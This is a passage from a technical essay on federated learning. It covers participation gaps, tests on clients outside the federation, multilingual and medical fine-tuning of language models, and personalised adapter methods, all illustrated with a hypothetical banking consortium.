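More records per bank reduce only the first two terms. The other two depend on the number of banks and would remain even if every bank had infinitely many customers. With $b = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is 0.71 for three banks, 0.27 for 20 and 0.04 for 1,000. The third term is larger for a language model, because its VC dimension far exceeds any realistic number of banks. The loss cannot exceed 1 anyway, so a bound this large gives no guarantee to a bank that buys the consortium's model. The bound mainly helps to show why collecting more data from existing members cannot substitute for adding new ones.

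Hu and colleagues also prove that the bound shrinks faster under further conditions, in proportion to $1/(mn) + 1/m$, without the square roots. These conditions hold, for example, when the loss is squared error and the models form a convex family, but neural networks of a fixed size do not form a convex family.

The bound also compares the trained model with $h^*$, which may itself be poor. If half the banks need the opposite advice from the other half, no single model serves them all. Hu and colleagues draw this conclusion and add that their positive answer for newcomers holds only on average, so an unusual newcomer may still get bad advice.

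*Generalization in Federated Learning* takes a different approach, based on how much the finished model reveals about who trained it. Imagine drawing banks in pairs and tossing a coin for each pair to decide which of the two will train. Let $V_i$ be the result of toss $i$, and let $I(W; V_i)$ be the information that the model's weights $W$ give about it to someone who knows test data from both banks. For a loss between 0 and 1, the participation gap is at most the average over the pairs of

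$$\mathbb{E}\sqrt{2\, I(W; V_i)}.$$

If nobody could tell from the model which bank had trained, the gap would be zero. If someone could always tell, $I$ would be $\ln 2$ and the bound would be 1.18, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

Differential privacy limits this information directly by adding noise to training, so that one participant's data can change the probability of any resulting model by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. With three banks, the paper's result limits the participation gap to 0.82 for $\varepsilon = 1$ and to 0.08 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the model can hardly depend on any one bank's customers. A model that learned nothing from any participant would have no participation gap on average, so a small gap is useful only if the model also scores well.

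Both results assume that the participants are drawn independently from the population. Banks that chose to form a consortium do not meet this assumption, so the theory does not strictly cover even a fourth European bank.

### A new bank and a new market

A bank in Brazil has different products, tax rules and language, so it does not belong to the population from which the European banks came. If $L_Q(w)$ is the expected loss in the new market, the total drop from the training data is

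$$L_Q(w) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k F_k(w) = \bigl(L_Q(w) - L(w)\bigr) + \text{participation gap} + \text{out-of-sample gap}.$$

The bounds above cover only the last two terms. For a given model, the first term depends on how the two markets differ, so recruiting more European banks does not guarantee that the model will perform well in Brazil.

In *Beyond the Federation*, Ma, Li and Peng (2024) ran tests that fall between these two cases. They often excluded a whole region from training, which is a harder test than excluding clients at random. None of the models was a language model. The table compares FedAvg with training on pooled data, using only scores from held-out clients.

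| Task and measure | Training clients | Outsiders | FedAvg | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting patients' deaths (AUC, where 50 is guessing) | 58 hospitals in three US regions | 14 hospitals in the West | 57.2 | 67.0 |
| Outlining brain tumours (overlap, out of 100) | 15 institutions | 5 other institutions | 71.5 | 83.1 |
| Forecasting temperatures (squared error) | 24 eastern US states | 24 western states | 0.63 | 0.40 |
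| Forecasting temperatures (squared error) | 24 northern US states | 24 southern states | 2.02 | 1.45 |

For the temperature forecasts, Ma and colleagues also report errors on new data from the participating states. With FedAvg, the error was 0.23 in the East and 0.16 in the North, but almost three times as high in the West and 13 times as high in the South. The error also rose about fourfold in the West and elevenfold in the South after centralised training, so forecasts for a new region were worse even without federated training.

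These ratios probably overstate the harm to states that did not train the model. Temperatures in the South may be harder for any model to predict, and measuring how much of the error was avoidable would require a model trained on southern states.

For the western hospitals, the FedAvg model scored ten points lower than the centralised model. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues' federated models were at most 3.3 points behind centralised ones for institutions that had not taken part in training.

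Ma and colleagues propose a method that gives some clients more weight. The server compares the clients' models, links those that are similar, and gives each client a starting weight $p_k$ that is higher if it lies on many of the shortest paths between others. It then trains the model on

$$\min_{w} \max_{\lambda}\; \sum_k \lambda_k F_k(w) - q\, D(\lambda \,\|\, p),$$

where the weights $\lambda_k$ add up to one and $D$ measures how far they are from the starting weights. The maximum shifts weight towards clients with a high loss, while the penalty keeps it near clients that resemble many others. This raised the score by 1.2 points at the western hospitals and by 2.8 on brain tumours, which still left both well below centralised training.

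### Language models at hospitals outside the federation

Few studies of federated language models test them on clients that took no part in training, and the clearest examples are medical. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to find medical problems, tests, drugs and treatments in clinical notes. They first trained with two clients, one holding intensive-care notes (MIMIC-III) and the other sample reports (MTSamples), then added a third, the clinics of UT Physicians in Texas. Scores are F1 out of 100 and count an item only if the model marks exactly the right words.

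| Test notes | Two clients train | Three clients train |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 85.0 | 80.3 |
| MTSamples | 86.6 | 86.2 |
| UT Physicians | 84.0 (outsider) | 89.8 |
| i2b2 | 86.0 (outsider) | 85.2 (outsider) |
| Yale | 72.0 (outsider) | 73.0 (outsider) |

Testing the same client with and without its participation gives a better measure of what it loses by staying out than comparing different clients. With two clients participating, the participants averaged 85.8 and the first two outsiders 85.0, but the score for UT Physicians rose by 5.8 points when it joined. The difference between the averages was smaller because UT Physicians' notes are apparently easier than the others for a model that has trained on similar ones.

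Adding UT Physicians did little for the remaining institutions outside the training, as the score fell slightly on i2b2 and rose slightly at Yale. The score on MIMIC-III also fell, by almost five points. More clients should help outside institutions on average, but adding one client to two is far too small a sample to test that.

The i2b2 notes are also only a partial test of how the model would perform at a new institution. Some come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the hospital that supplied MIMIC-III, and researchers had relabelled the notes under the same rules as the training notes. A new institution may use different rules, for example on whether to label "mild chest pain" or only "chest pain" as the problem, and this concept shift would lower the model's score there.

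Yale is a better test of a new institution, and the model scored much lower there. Federated fine-tuning still raised its score far above the original 39.7, nearly matching the 73.3 of a model trained on the three clients' pooled data. Federated training was therefore not the main reason for the low score. The test covered only 291 sentences from four patients. No model had trained on Yale's notes, so it is unclear whether the score was low because the notes were harder or because the model had not been trained on them.

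In *Pub2FedIE*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same three clients and kept i2b2 out of training. They repeated each experiment with nine combinations of starting adapters and random seeds, which few studies of language models do. Their method trains the adapter on public biomedical texts before federated training. When each client then trained for only 30 steps, this first stage raised Qwen3.5-9B's average F1 for participants and its score on i2b2 by 14.8 points each. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 18.7 and 15.9 points, respectively. Training on public texts thus helped the outsider nearly as much as the participants, although the participants' gain shrank to about one point after 480 steps.

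An institution that did not train the shared model may need it much less if it has plenty of its own data. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) trained models on 122,251 intensive-care stays in three health systems. The models learned from sequences of coded medical events, much as a language model learns from text. Even pooling all three systems' records gave only a modest improvement over training on one system's full data, and data from several systems helped most when local data were scarce. The researchers regard achieving a reliable benefit at the target site as the main unsolved problem.

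### Differences of language

Banks in a new market may also write their records in another language. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Flow of Knowledge*, gave three clients medical exam questions from China, the United States and India. All three trained the federated model, so its scores say nothing about outsiders. But the researchers also trained an adapter on each client alone and tested it on the other two. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, in percent of questions answered correctly:

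| Adapter trained on | Chinese exam | US exam | Indian exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.5 | 41.0 | 34.0 |
| Chinese exam | 68.2 | 44.9 | 44.7 |
| US exam | 63.1 | 48.4 | 44.2 |
| Indian exam | 59.6 | 40.1 | 46.6 |

On exams they had not trained on, the adapters scored higher than the original model in five of six cases. The exception was the Indian adapter, which got 12 fewer of the US exam's 1,273 questions right, a difference that could easily be chance. With two larger models, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, the adapters scored higher in all twelve cases.

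Language was apparently not the main obstacle, since the Chinese adapter did better on the US exam than the Indian adapter did, even though the Indian and US exams are both in English. The Chinese adapter also raised the score on the Indian exam by 10.7 points, almost as much as the 12.6 points from training on that exam itself. Both adapters may mainly have improved the small model's handling of multiple-choice questions rather than its medical knowledge.

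*Pretrained Models for Multilingual Federated Learning* (Weller, Marone and colleagues, 2022) compares training in which each client has only one language with an IID control in which texts are assigned to clients at random. Every tested language was also used in training, so the experiment measures how much language skew hurts performance for participants, not how well the model works for outsiders.

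Giving each client data in only one language usually reduced the performance of pretrained models only slightly. When sorting news articles by topic, their accuracy averaged 88.3% with IID clients and 86.7% with one language per client. For models that started from random weights, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 74.4%. In two translation tests, pretrained models lost 0.1 and 0.3 BLEU points. With one language per client, they were slightly better at predicting hidden words in European Parliament speeches but worse on United Nations documents.

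The average for news articles understates the loss in Russian, where accuracy fell from 89.1% to 84.5%. The other four languages lost between 0.7 and 1.5 points. The Russian scores varied by only about a point across three training runs, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

In *Optimizing Multilingual LLMs via Federated Learning* (2026), clients ranged from fully monolingual to increasingly multilingual. Making clients more multilingual generally improved the average score and made results more even across languages, particularly for low-resource languages. This comparison also involved languages for which training data existed, and the researchers call for stricter splits to isolate transfer between languages.

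These results are encouraging for using a model in a country whose language was covered in its pretraining. They are weaker evidence that a model will work where rules and products differ. The treatment for a heart attack is much the same in Beijing and Delhi, but the best bond for a saver depends on where the saver pays tax. FedFLARKO cannot test whether a model adapts to such differences, because its assets trade in 38 markets but its customers all belong to one Greek bank.

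### A lower score without any harm

An institution can have a lower score than the participants even if the model treats each kind of customer equally well everywhere. Suppose that the model's accuracy is 0.80 for mass customers and 0.60 for premium customers at every bank. A bank with 80% mass and 20% premium customers gets

$$0.8 \times 0.80 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.76,$$

while one with the opposite mix gets

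$$0.2 \times 0.80 + 0.8 \times 0.60 = 0.64.$$

If the first bank had helped train the model and the second had not, their scores would differ by 12 points. Training on the second bank's customers might not raise that bank's score, because premium customers may be harder to predict.

To separate the two causes, let $p_g$ and $q_g$ be the shares of group $g$ at the participant and the newcomer, and let $a_g$ and $b_g$ be the model's accuracy for that group at each bank. The difference between the newcomer's score and the participant's is

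$$\sum_g (q_g - p_g)\, a_g + \sum_g q_g\, (b_g - a_g).$$

The first sum is the effect of the customer mix, and the second is the effect of lower accuracy on the same kind of customer. If accuracy for the newcomer's premium customers were 0.55 instead of 0.60, the newcomer's overall score would be 0.60. Of the 16-point difference, 12 points would come from the mix and 4 from lower accuracy.

A favourable customer mix can also hide lower accuracy within each group. If 95% of a newcomer's customers were mass customers, and the model's accuracy was 0.77 for mass customers and 0.57 for premium customers, its overall accuracy would be 0.76. This would match the participant's overall accuracy, even though the model would be three percentage points less accurate for each group.

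Randomly selecting participants removes this problem if there are many clients. In the handwriting tests of Yuan and colleagues, 272 writers took part in training, so participants and outsiders probably had much the same mix on average. With four outsiders among 20 banks, or an excluded region, a difference in mix can easily account for the whole gap. Comparing the same customer group across banks is also imperfect, since a private bank's premium customers may have more complicated finances than a savings bank's.

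### A test that would isolate the harm

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by always comparing different models on the same outsiders' customers. For 20 simulated banks, the test could go like this:

1. Set four whole banks aside, and withhold a fifth of the customers at each of the other 16. Each customer must belong to only one bank, and all of a customer's records must stay on the same side of the split, or the model will be tested on people it already knows.
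2. Train the federated model on the 16 banks' remaining records.
3. Train an IID control by shuffling those same records among the 16 banks, keeping each bank's dataset size, the number of rounds and all other settings. The four outsiders' records must stay out of the shuffle.
4. Repeat both with several random seeds, and then with new partitions of the customers and new outsiders.
5. Report accuracy for each customer group and each bank, including the worst one, for participants and outsiders alike.

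The difference between the two models on the outsiders' customers is the harm that skewed training does to outsiders. The customer mix cannot cause it, because the customers are identical. Three further models would answer related questions:

| Compare the skewed federated model with | The difference on the outsider's customers measures |
|---|---|
| The original model | Whether fine-tuning helped the outsider at all |
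| A federated model that also trained on the outsider's other customers | What the outsider loses by staying out |
| A model trained by the outsider alone | Whether the outsider needs the shared model |

Adding new partitions matters more than adding test customers. Results from a thousand customers at each of four banks may still reflect something peculiar to those four banks. Researchers should average the results across seeds within each partition, then calculate the uncertainty from the differences between partitions. With five partitions whose effects have a standard deviation of two points, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.5 points either side of the average.

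The worst bank's score can mislead because the lowest of many noisy scores will look bad by chance. If 20 banks each had a true accuracy of 70% and 100 test customers, the lowest score would typically be about 61%. The fair comparison is with the same bank's score under the IID control or in new runs.

Participants and outsiders need separate scores because a method can help one group while harming the other. *Prompt Estimation from Prototypes for Federated Prompt Tuning of Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that pFedPG, which tailors the model closely to each participant, was very accurate for participants but did poorly for new clients on CIFAR-100 with ten image classes per client. Its designers had not intended it for new clients.

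Studies of language models have so far carried out only parts of this test:

| Study | Clients that never trained | IID control | Repeated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Up to three | Random sites, but only with a smaller model | None reported |
| Cao and colleagues | One | No | Nine combinations |
| Chen and colleagues | Only for adapters trained on one client | No | None reported |
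| Weller and colleagues | None | Yes | Three seeds for classification |

Li and colleagues came close to measuring how skew between clients affects performance on notes from outside the federation. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model with their three original clients, and also with up to ten artificial sites made by pooling the clients' notes and dividing them at random. They could have measured the effect by comparing the model trained with the original clients to the one trained with three random sites, using outside notes, but they used the random sites only to study how performance changes with the number of clients.

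A real consortium of three banks can run a smaller version by training on each pair of banks and testing on the third. Three results are too few to predict how well the model would work for a fourth bank, but each member would still learn how well a model trained without its customers' data works for them.

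## When several models serve clients better than one

A shared model can also serve a bank badly even when that bank helped train it. Suppose a prompt describes a cautious customer with €50,000 to invest. A bond is the right answer for 90% of such customers at the savings bank but only 20% at the broker, and the prompt doesn't show which bank sent it. If both banks send the prompt equally often, a single model does best by always recommending a bond, which is right 55% of the time. Separate models would be right 90% of the time at the savings bank and 80% at the broker.

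More training cannot close this gap. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the two banks' distributions of right answers to the same prompt, and let $Q$ be the distribution that the shared model produces. The smallest average loss from sharing is

$$\min_Q \; \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P_1 \,\|\, Q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P_2 \,\|\, Q) = \mathrm{JS}(P_1, P_2),$$

the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the banks' answers to that prompt. Here it is 0.40 bits. If the banks differ only in their mix of customers, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the same for every prompt. The divergence is then zero, and one model can be the best for both banks.

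The easiest remedy is to add the missing information to the prompt. The bank's name would be enough for banks that took part in training, but a new bank's name wouldn't help because the model wasn't trained on it. The customer's country and tax status are more useful, because a new bank's customers may have the same ones as people in the training data. Separate models make more sense when the banks can't tell what makes their customers different, or have no record of it.

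### Separate models need more data

A bank that trains alone avoids conflicts with other banks but loses the benefit of their data. *Negative transfer* occurs when joining federated training gives a client a worse model than training alone.

Suppose two banks each estimate one number from their own records, with an expected squared error of $s$, and the two true values differ by $\delta$. If both banks use the average of their estimates, each has an expected squared error of $s/2 + \delta^2/4$. If each bank instead gives its own estimate a weight of $a$ and the other bank's a weight of $1-a$, the expected squared error is smallest when $a = (s+\delta^2)/(2s+\delta^2)$.

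| Error of each estimate, $s$ | Squared difference between banks, $\delta^2$ | Alone | Plain average | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.095 |

In the last row, the banks have ten times as much data. The plain average is now far worse than training alone, and even the best mix barely improves on training alone. In theory the best mix is never worse than training alone, but a bank has to estimate the right weight from limited data and may get it wrong.

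Personalised methods search for such a mix for language models. Most of the experiments below give clients different tasks. The prompt usually identifies the task, so one sufficiently flexible model could learn them all. These experiments mainly test how much small adapters interfere with one another when the server averages them, and are weaker evidence about concept shift.

### A shared adapter and a private one

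Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FedALT*, let each client keep its own adapter from round to round. Applied to the banks, a round goes like this:

1. Each bank sends its adapter to the server.
2. For each bank, the server averages the other banks' adapters into a "rest-of-the-world" adapter and sends it back.
3. The bank freezes that adapter and continues training its own.
4. At the same time, it trains a small mixer, which decides how much weight each adapter gets for a given input.

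The output for bank $k$ is

$$y = W_0x + \alpha_k(x)\,B_kA_kx + \bigl(1-\alpha_k(x)\bigr)\,\bar B_{-k}\bar A_{-k}x,$$

where $\bar B_{-k}$ and $\bar A_{-k}$ are the averages over the other banks and $\alpha_k(x)$ comes from the mixer, which never leaves the bank. FedAvg would overwrite the bank's adapter with the average at the start of every round.

Bian and colleagues tested this on Llama2-7B with eight clients, each with a different language task:

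| Client's task | Alone | FedAvg | FedALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 73.8 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Coreference (what a pronoun refers to) | 74.6 | 77.1 | 83.0 |
| Natural language inference | 58.7 | 59.5 | 67.7 |
| Paraphrase detection | 71.0 | 72.3 | 77.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 55.8 | 53.4 | 59.4 |
| Sentiment analysis | 46.6 | 46.8 | 51.6 |
| Turning structured data into text | 55.1 | 49.2 | 53.1 |
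| Text classification | 67.2 | 66.4 | 71.6 |
| Average | 62.8 | 62.2 | 67.6 |

FedAvg did worse than local training for four of the eight clients. FedALT did better for seven, but scored two points lower for the client that turned structured data into text. All the other federated methods in the comparison also did worse than local training on that task. One of them, FedDPA, which combines a global adapter with a local one using a fixed weight, did worse for the text-classification client too.

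In a second experiment, two clients used different datasets for the task of turning structured data into text. With FedALT, one scored 3.4 points higher than when it trained alone, and the other scored 1.3 points lower. A loss this small could be due to chance, but it shows why a client such as a bank should check its own score before it joins.

Freezing the shared adapter seems to help. When clients trained both adapters, the average fell from 67.6 to 65.8, even though they had more parameters to train.

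### Clusters of similar clients

When a Greek savings bank receives a plain average of all other clients, a private bank counts as much in that average as another savings bank does. Clustering restricts the averaging to similar clients.

In FedLEASE, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive LoRA Experts Allocation and Selection for Federated Fine-Tuning*, clients first train briefly on their own. The server then compares their $B$ matrices, using one minus the cosine similarity, averaged over the model's layers, as the distance. It tries several numbers of clusters and chooses the one with the highest average silhouette,

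$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)},$$

where $a_i$ is client $i$'s average distance to the rest of its cluster and $b_i$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means that the clusters are clearly separate.

From then on, the server averages adapters only within clusters, but sends every cluster's adapter to all clients. Each client trains its own cluster's adapter and a router that can also use the other clusters' adapters. The server also averages the routers within each cluster.

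Wang and colleagues used 16 clients, four for each of four English language-understanding tasks. Four adapters, each shared by a cluster of clients, reached an average accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 82.0% for a single adapter shared by all clients and 80.7% for 16 separate adapters. Quadrupling the single adapter's rank raised its accuracy to 83.8%, so limited capacity explains part of the gap. In a smaller test in which all four clients had the same task, one averaged adapter did better than four separate ones.

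FedLEASE can't choose a single adapter, even when one would be best, because it always forms at least two clusters. With three banks, it would group the two most similar and leave the third alone, even if all three served nearly identical customers, because a client alone in its cluster is usually assigned a silhouette of zero. In the experiment with 16 clients and four different tasks, the best average silhouette was only 0.11, so the groups were not sharply separate.

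*CF-LoRA* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides training into stages. For the first four rounds, the server averages only the $A$ matrices, and each client keeps its own $B$. The server then groups clients by the similarity of their $B$ matrices into a preset number of clusters. For the remaining 46 rounds, all clients use the same frozen $A$, and the server averages $B$ within each cluster, which also avoids the LoRA averaging error.

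With 12 clients and a Dirichlet partition at $\alpha = 1$, CF-LoRA averaged 90.5% accuracy on language-understanding tasks, compared with 89.0% for FedAvg. Random clusters averaged 88.0%, so poor grouping can be worse than none. At $\alpha = 0.1$, CF-LoRA averaged 93.9% and FedAvg 78.4%.

The large gap at $\alpha = 0.1$ should be interpreted cautiously, because Yi and colleagues gave each client's test data the same label skew as its training data. With two labels equally common overall, a model that always predicted its client's most frequent label would be right about nine times in ten. Clustered adapters can learn to favour the labels most common among their clients, but a single shared adapter can't favour opposite labels for different clients. This would also explain why CF-LoRA scored higher with more skew. A bank may benefit from a model that favours the product its customers usually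 buy, but the same bias could mislead a newcomer.

Similarity between $B$ matrices is also an imperfect guide to which clients should share a model. Comparing the matrices is meaningful only if all clients start from the same $A$. In the earlier example, the factor pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ had the same product, but their $B$ factors have opposite signs. Label skew alone also pushed the $B$ matrices apart in a test by Yi and colleagues, so two banks that follow the same rule for different customers could end up in separate clusters even though one model would serve both.

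### Experts that clients choose or add

*Unlocking Personalized Knowledge in Federated Large Language Model* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents FLEx, which gives each client an extra expert in every expert layer of a mixture-of-experts model. To create it, the client runs its own data through the layer's experts and copies the one whose output alone is closest to the whole layer's output. The client then trains an adapter for the copy and a gate that controls the copy's influence, and keeps both private. The original experts stay frozen, and the server averages only the adapters in the attention layers.

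Liu and colleagues tested FLEx on a Qwen model with three clients, one each for general instructions, finance and medicine. The scores are ROUGE-L:

| Client's domain | Alone | FedAvg | FLEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 31.3 | 30.1 | 31.5 |
| Finance | 28.6 | 28.2 | 29.9 |
| Medicine | 30.9 | 30.1 | 31.3 |
| Average | 30.3 | 29.4 | 30.9 |

In one test, FedAvg did not beat local training in any domain, and none of six variants, including FedProx and SCAFFOLD, beat local training on average. FLEx did, but by only 0.6 points. In another test, where each client had one task, FLEx had the best average but scored 40.1 on information extraction, compared with 40.9 for the client that trained alone.

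With a milder split of four tasks among ten clients ($\alpha = 1$), FedAvg and FLEx both scored 37.5 and local training scored 36.9. Private experts did not improve on FedAvg here, which fits the simple calculation above, where a plain average is already close to the best mix when clients are similar.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine private adapters with clusters in a method called FLAME, which is unrelated to the 2025 system of the same name. Each client trains its own adapter and receives several frozen ones: an average of the adapters from the other clients in its cluster, and one average for each other cluster. A private router mixes these adapters for each piece of text and always includes the client's own. The server again forms the clusters by comparing $B$ matrices.

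### How much comes from sharing

Many papers on personalised methods use FedAvg as their main comparison, but if averaging does harm, a method can beat FedAvg simply by sharing less. Xiang and colleagues therefore included clients that trained alone with the same amount of local training. They used Llama-3.2-1B and 12 clients, three for each of four tasks, with 600 training examples per client.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Difference from training alone |
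|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 73.6 | −4.9 |
| Alone | 78.5 | 0 |
| FedDPA | 78.7 | +0.3 |
| FedLEASE | 79.0 | +0.6 |
| FedALT | 79.1 | +0.6 |
| FLAME | 80.9 | +2.4 |

FedDPA, FedLEASE and FedALT all beat FedAvg by more than five points, but almost all of that lead came from avoiding the damage caused by averaging. Their gains over clients training alone were smaller than the variation between runs. FedALT's gain was also far below the 4.7 points that Bian and colleagues found with a larger model and other tasks, so the benefit depends heavily on the setting. FLAME's gain is more convincing, although its designers ran the experiment themselves and averaged only three runs.

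In *Federated Nested Learning*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much averaging harms each client by comparing its accuracy before and after the server replaces its local adapter with the averaged one. They divided MMLU among five clients by subject, such as law, medicine and mathematics. Their method, FedNL, gives the model a small memory that it updates while reading a prompt. The server averages the rules for updating this memory, while its contents stay with the client.

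With FedNL, the drop in score after averaging was close to zero for every client, while FedAvg caused larger drops for some. However, a small drop does not mean that a client has a good model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the law client scored 44.5% with FedNL and 47.0% with FedAvg, a difference of only five questions out of 200. If averaging barely lowered its FedNL score, its local model must have been weak to begin with. A consortium should look at the final score as well as the drop.

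### What a newcomer can use

A bank's private adapter fits its current customers. A bank that has just joined the federation has no private adapter, and one borrowed from another bank may not suit its customers.

In *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, Ban and Ji (2025) gave eight clients different language tasks and tested each client's model on all eight. The average ROUGE-1 score was 44.3 when clients shared $A$ and kept $B$ private, and 66.3 when they shared $B$ and kept $A$ private. In the main comparison, which appears to test clients on their own tasks, sharing $B$ gained only 1.3 points on Llama2-7B. Testing clients only on their own data can therefore almost completely hide how badly a private part works on other clients' tasks.

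Ban and Ji also found that the similarity between clients' $A$ matrices largely disappears when the matrices start from different random values, so it mostly reflects a common starting point. This calls into question a common reason for sharing $A$, which is Yi and colleagues' conclusion from the same similarity that the matrices hold general knowledge.

Keeping some parameters private to each client need not damage a model's other abilities. In their test of FLEx with one task per client, Liu and colleagues also scored the models on science and mathematics questions unrelated to the clients' tasks. FLEx averaged 49.7%, compared with 44.3% for local training and 43.9% for FedAvg. Freezing the original experts may have preserved the model's existing abilities.

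The methods leave newcomers with different amounts of work:

| Method | What the server averages | What stays private | What a newcomer can use at once | What it must first train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | All adapters | Nothing | The global adapter | Nothing |
| FedALT | The other clients' adapters | Adapter and mixer | An average of all participants' adapters | Its own adapter and mixer |
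| FedLEASE | Adapters and routers in each cluster | Nothing | Any cluster's adapter and router | A trial adapter, to find its cluster |
| CF-LoRA | $A$ for everyone, then $B$ in each cluster | Nothing after clustering | $A$ and any cluster's $B$ | A trial $B$, to find its cluster |
| FLEx | Attention adapters | Extra expert and gate | The attention adapter and original experts | An adapter for its expert, and a gate |
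| FLAME | Adapters in each cluster | Adapter and router | Every cluster's average | Its own adapter and router |

A new client in a clustered federation could skip the trial training and test every cluster's adapter on data from a few hundred of its own customers. If none fits, the client needs a new cluster, but Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their one-time grouping cannot adapt when clients join. In FLEx, a new client can choose its expert without labelled examples, because the choice depends only on the model's response to the client's texts, but it needs labelled examples to train that expert.

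A new client can use the shared parts of a model immediately, but they may work poorly without the private parts. In FedALT and FLEx, participants trained the two together, so the private parts may have learned something essential. FedNL avoids this problem because all its trained parameters are shared and its memory starts empty for each prompt. Chen and colleagues argue that FedNL can therefore adapt to a new client without training, but they tested only clients that had taken part in training.

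### How a consortium could choose

The banks can decide whether to use one model or several by training each kind and testing all of them at every bank. The comparison should include the global model after a little extra training at each bank, since this is the simplest form of personalisation.

Suppose the consortium got these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Savings bank's customers | Broker's customers | Private bank's customers |
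|---|---|---|---|
| Savings bank's own | 72 | 64 | 50 |
| Broker's own | 65 | 70 | 49 |
| Private bank's own | 51 | 50 | 66 |
| Global | 74 | 72 | 59 |
| Personalised for the private bank | 52 | 51 | 68 |

The savings bank and the broker should share the global model, because it outperforms each one's own model. The private bank scores seven points lower with the global model than with its own, but two points higher with a personalised one. That personalised model would be a poor choice for a newcomer, unless the newcomer also serves the very wealthy.

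Model travelling, described earlier, can help explain why the global model fails at the private bank. The consortium could test the private bank's own model on the savings bank's few wealthy customers. If the model works well for them, the two banks probably follow the same rule, and a larger adapter or more weight for the private bank might fix the global model. If it fails for them but works for similar customers at its own bank, concept shift is more likely, and the private bank needs either a better prompt or its own adapter.

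Detecting a two-point difference in accuracy between models requires a large test set. With 400 customers per bank and an accuracy of about 70%, two models tested on separate customers could differ by six points by chance alone, so each bank should test all the models on the same customers. It should also use one set of customers to choose its model and another to measure the accuracy it reports.

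To prepare for newcomers, the consortium can extend the earlier test that leaves out one bank at a time. The excluded bank first tests the global model, then personalises it with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled examples. The number of examples at which the personalised model overtakes the global one shows how much data a similar newcomer would need to benefit from its own model. The consortium can keep the global adapter for newcomers even if every member uses a personalised model.
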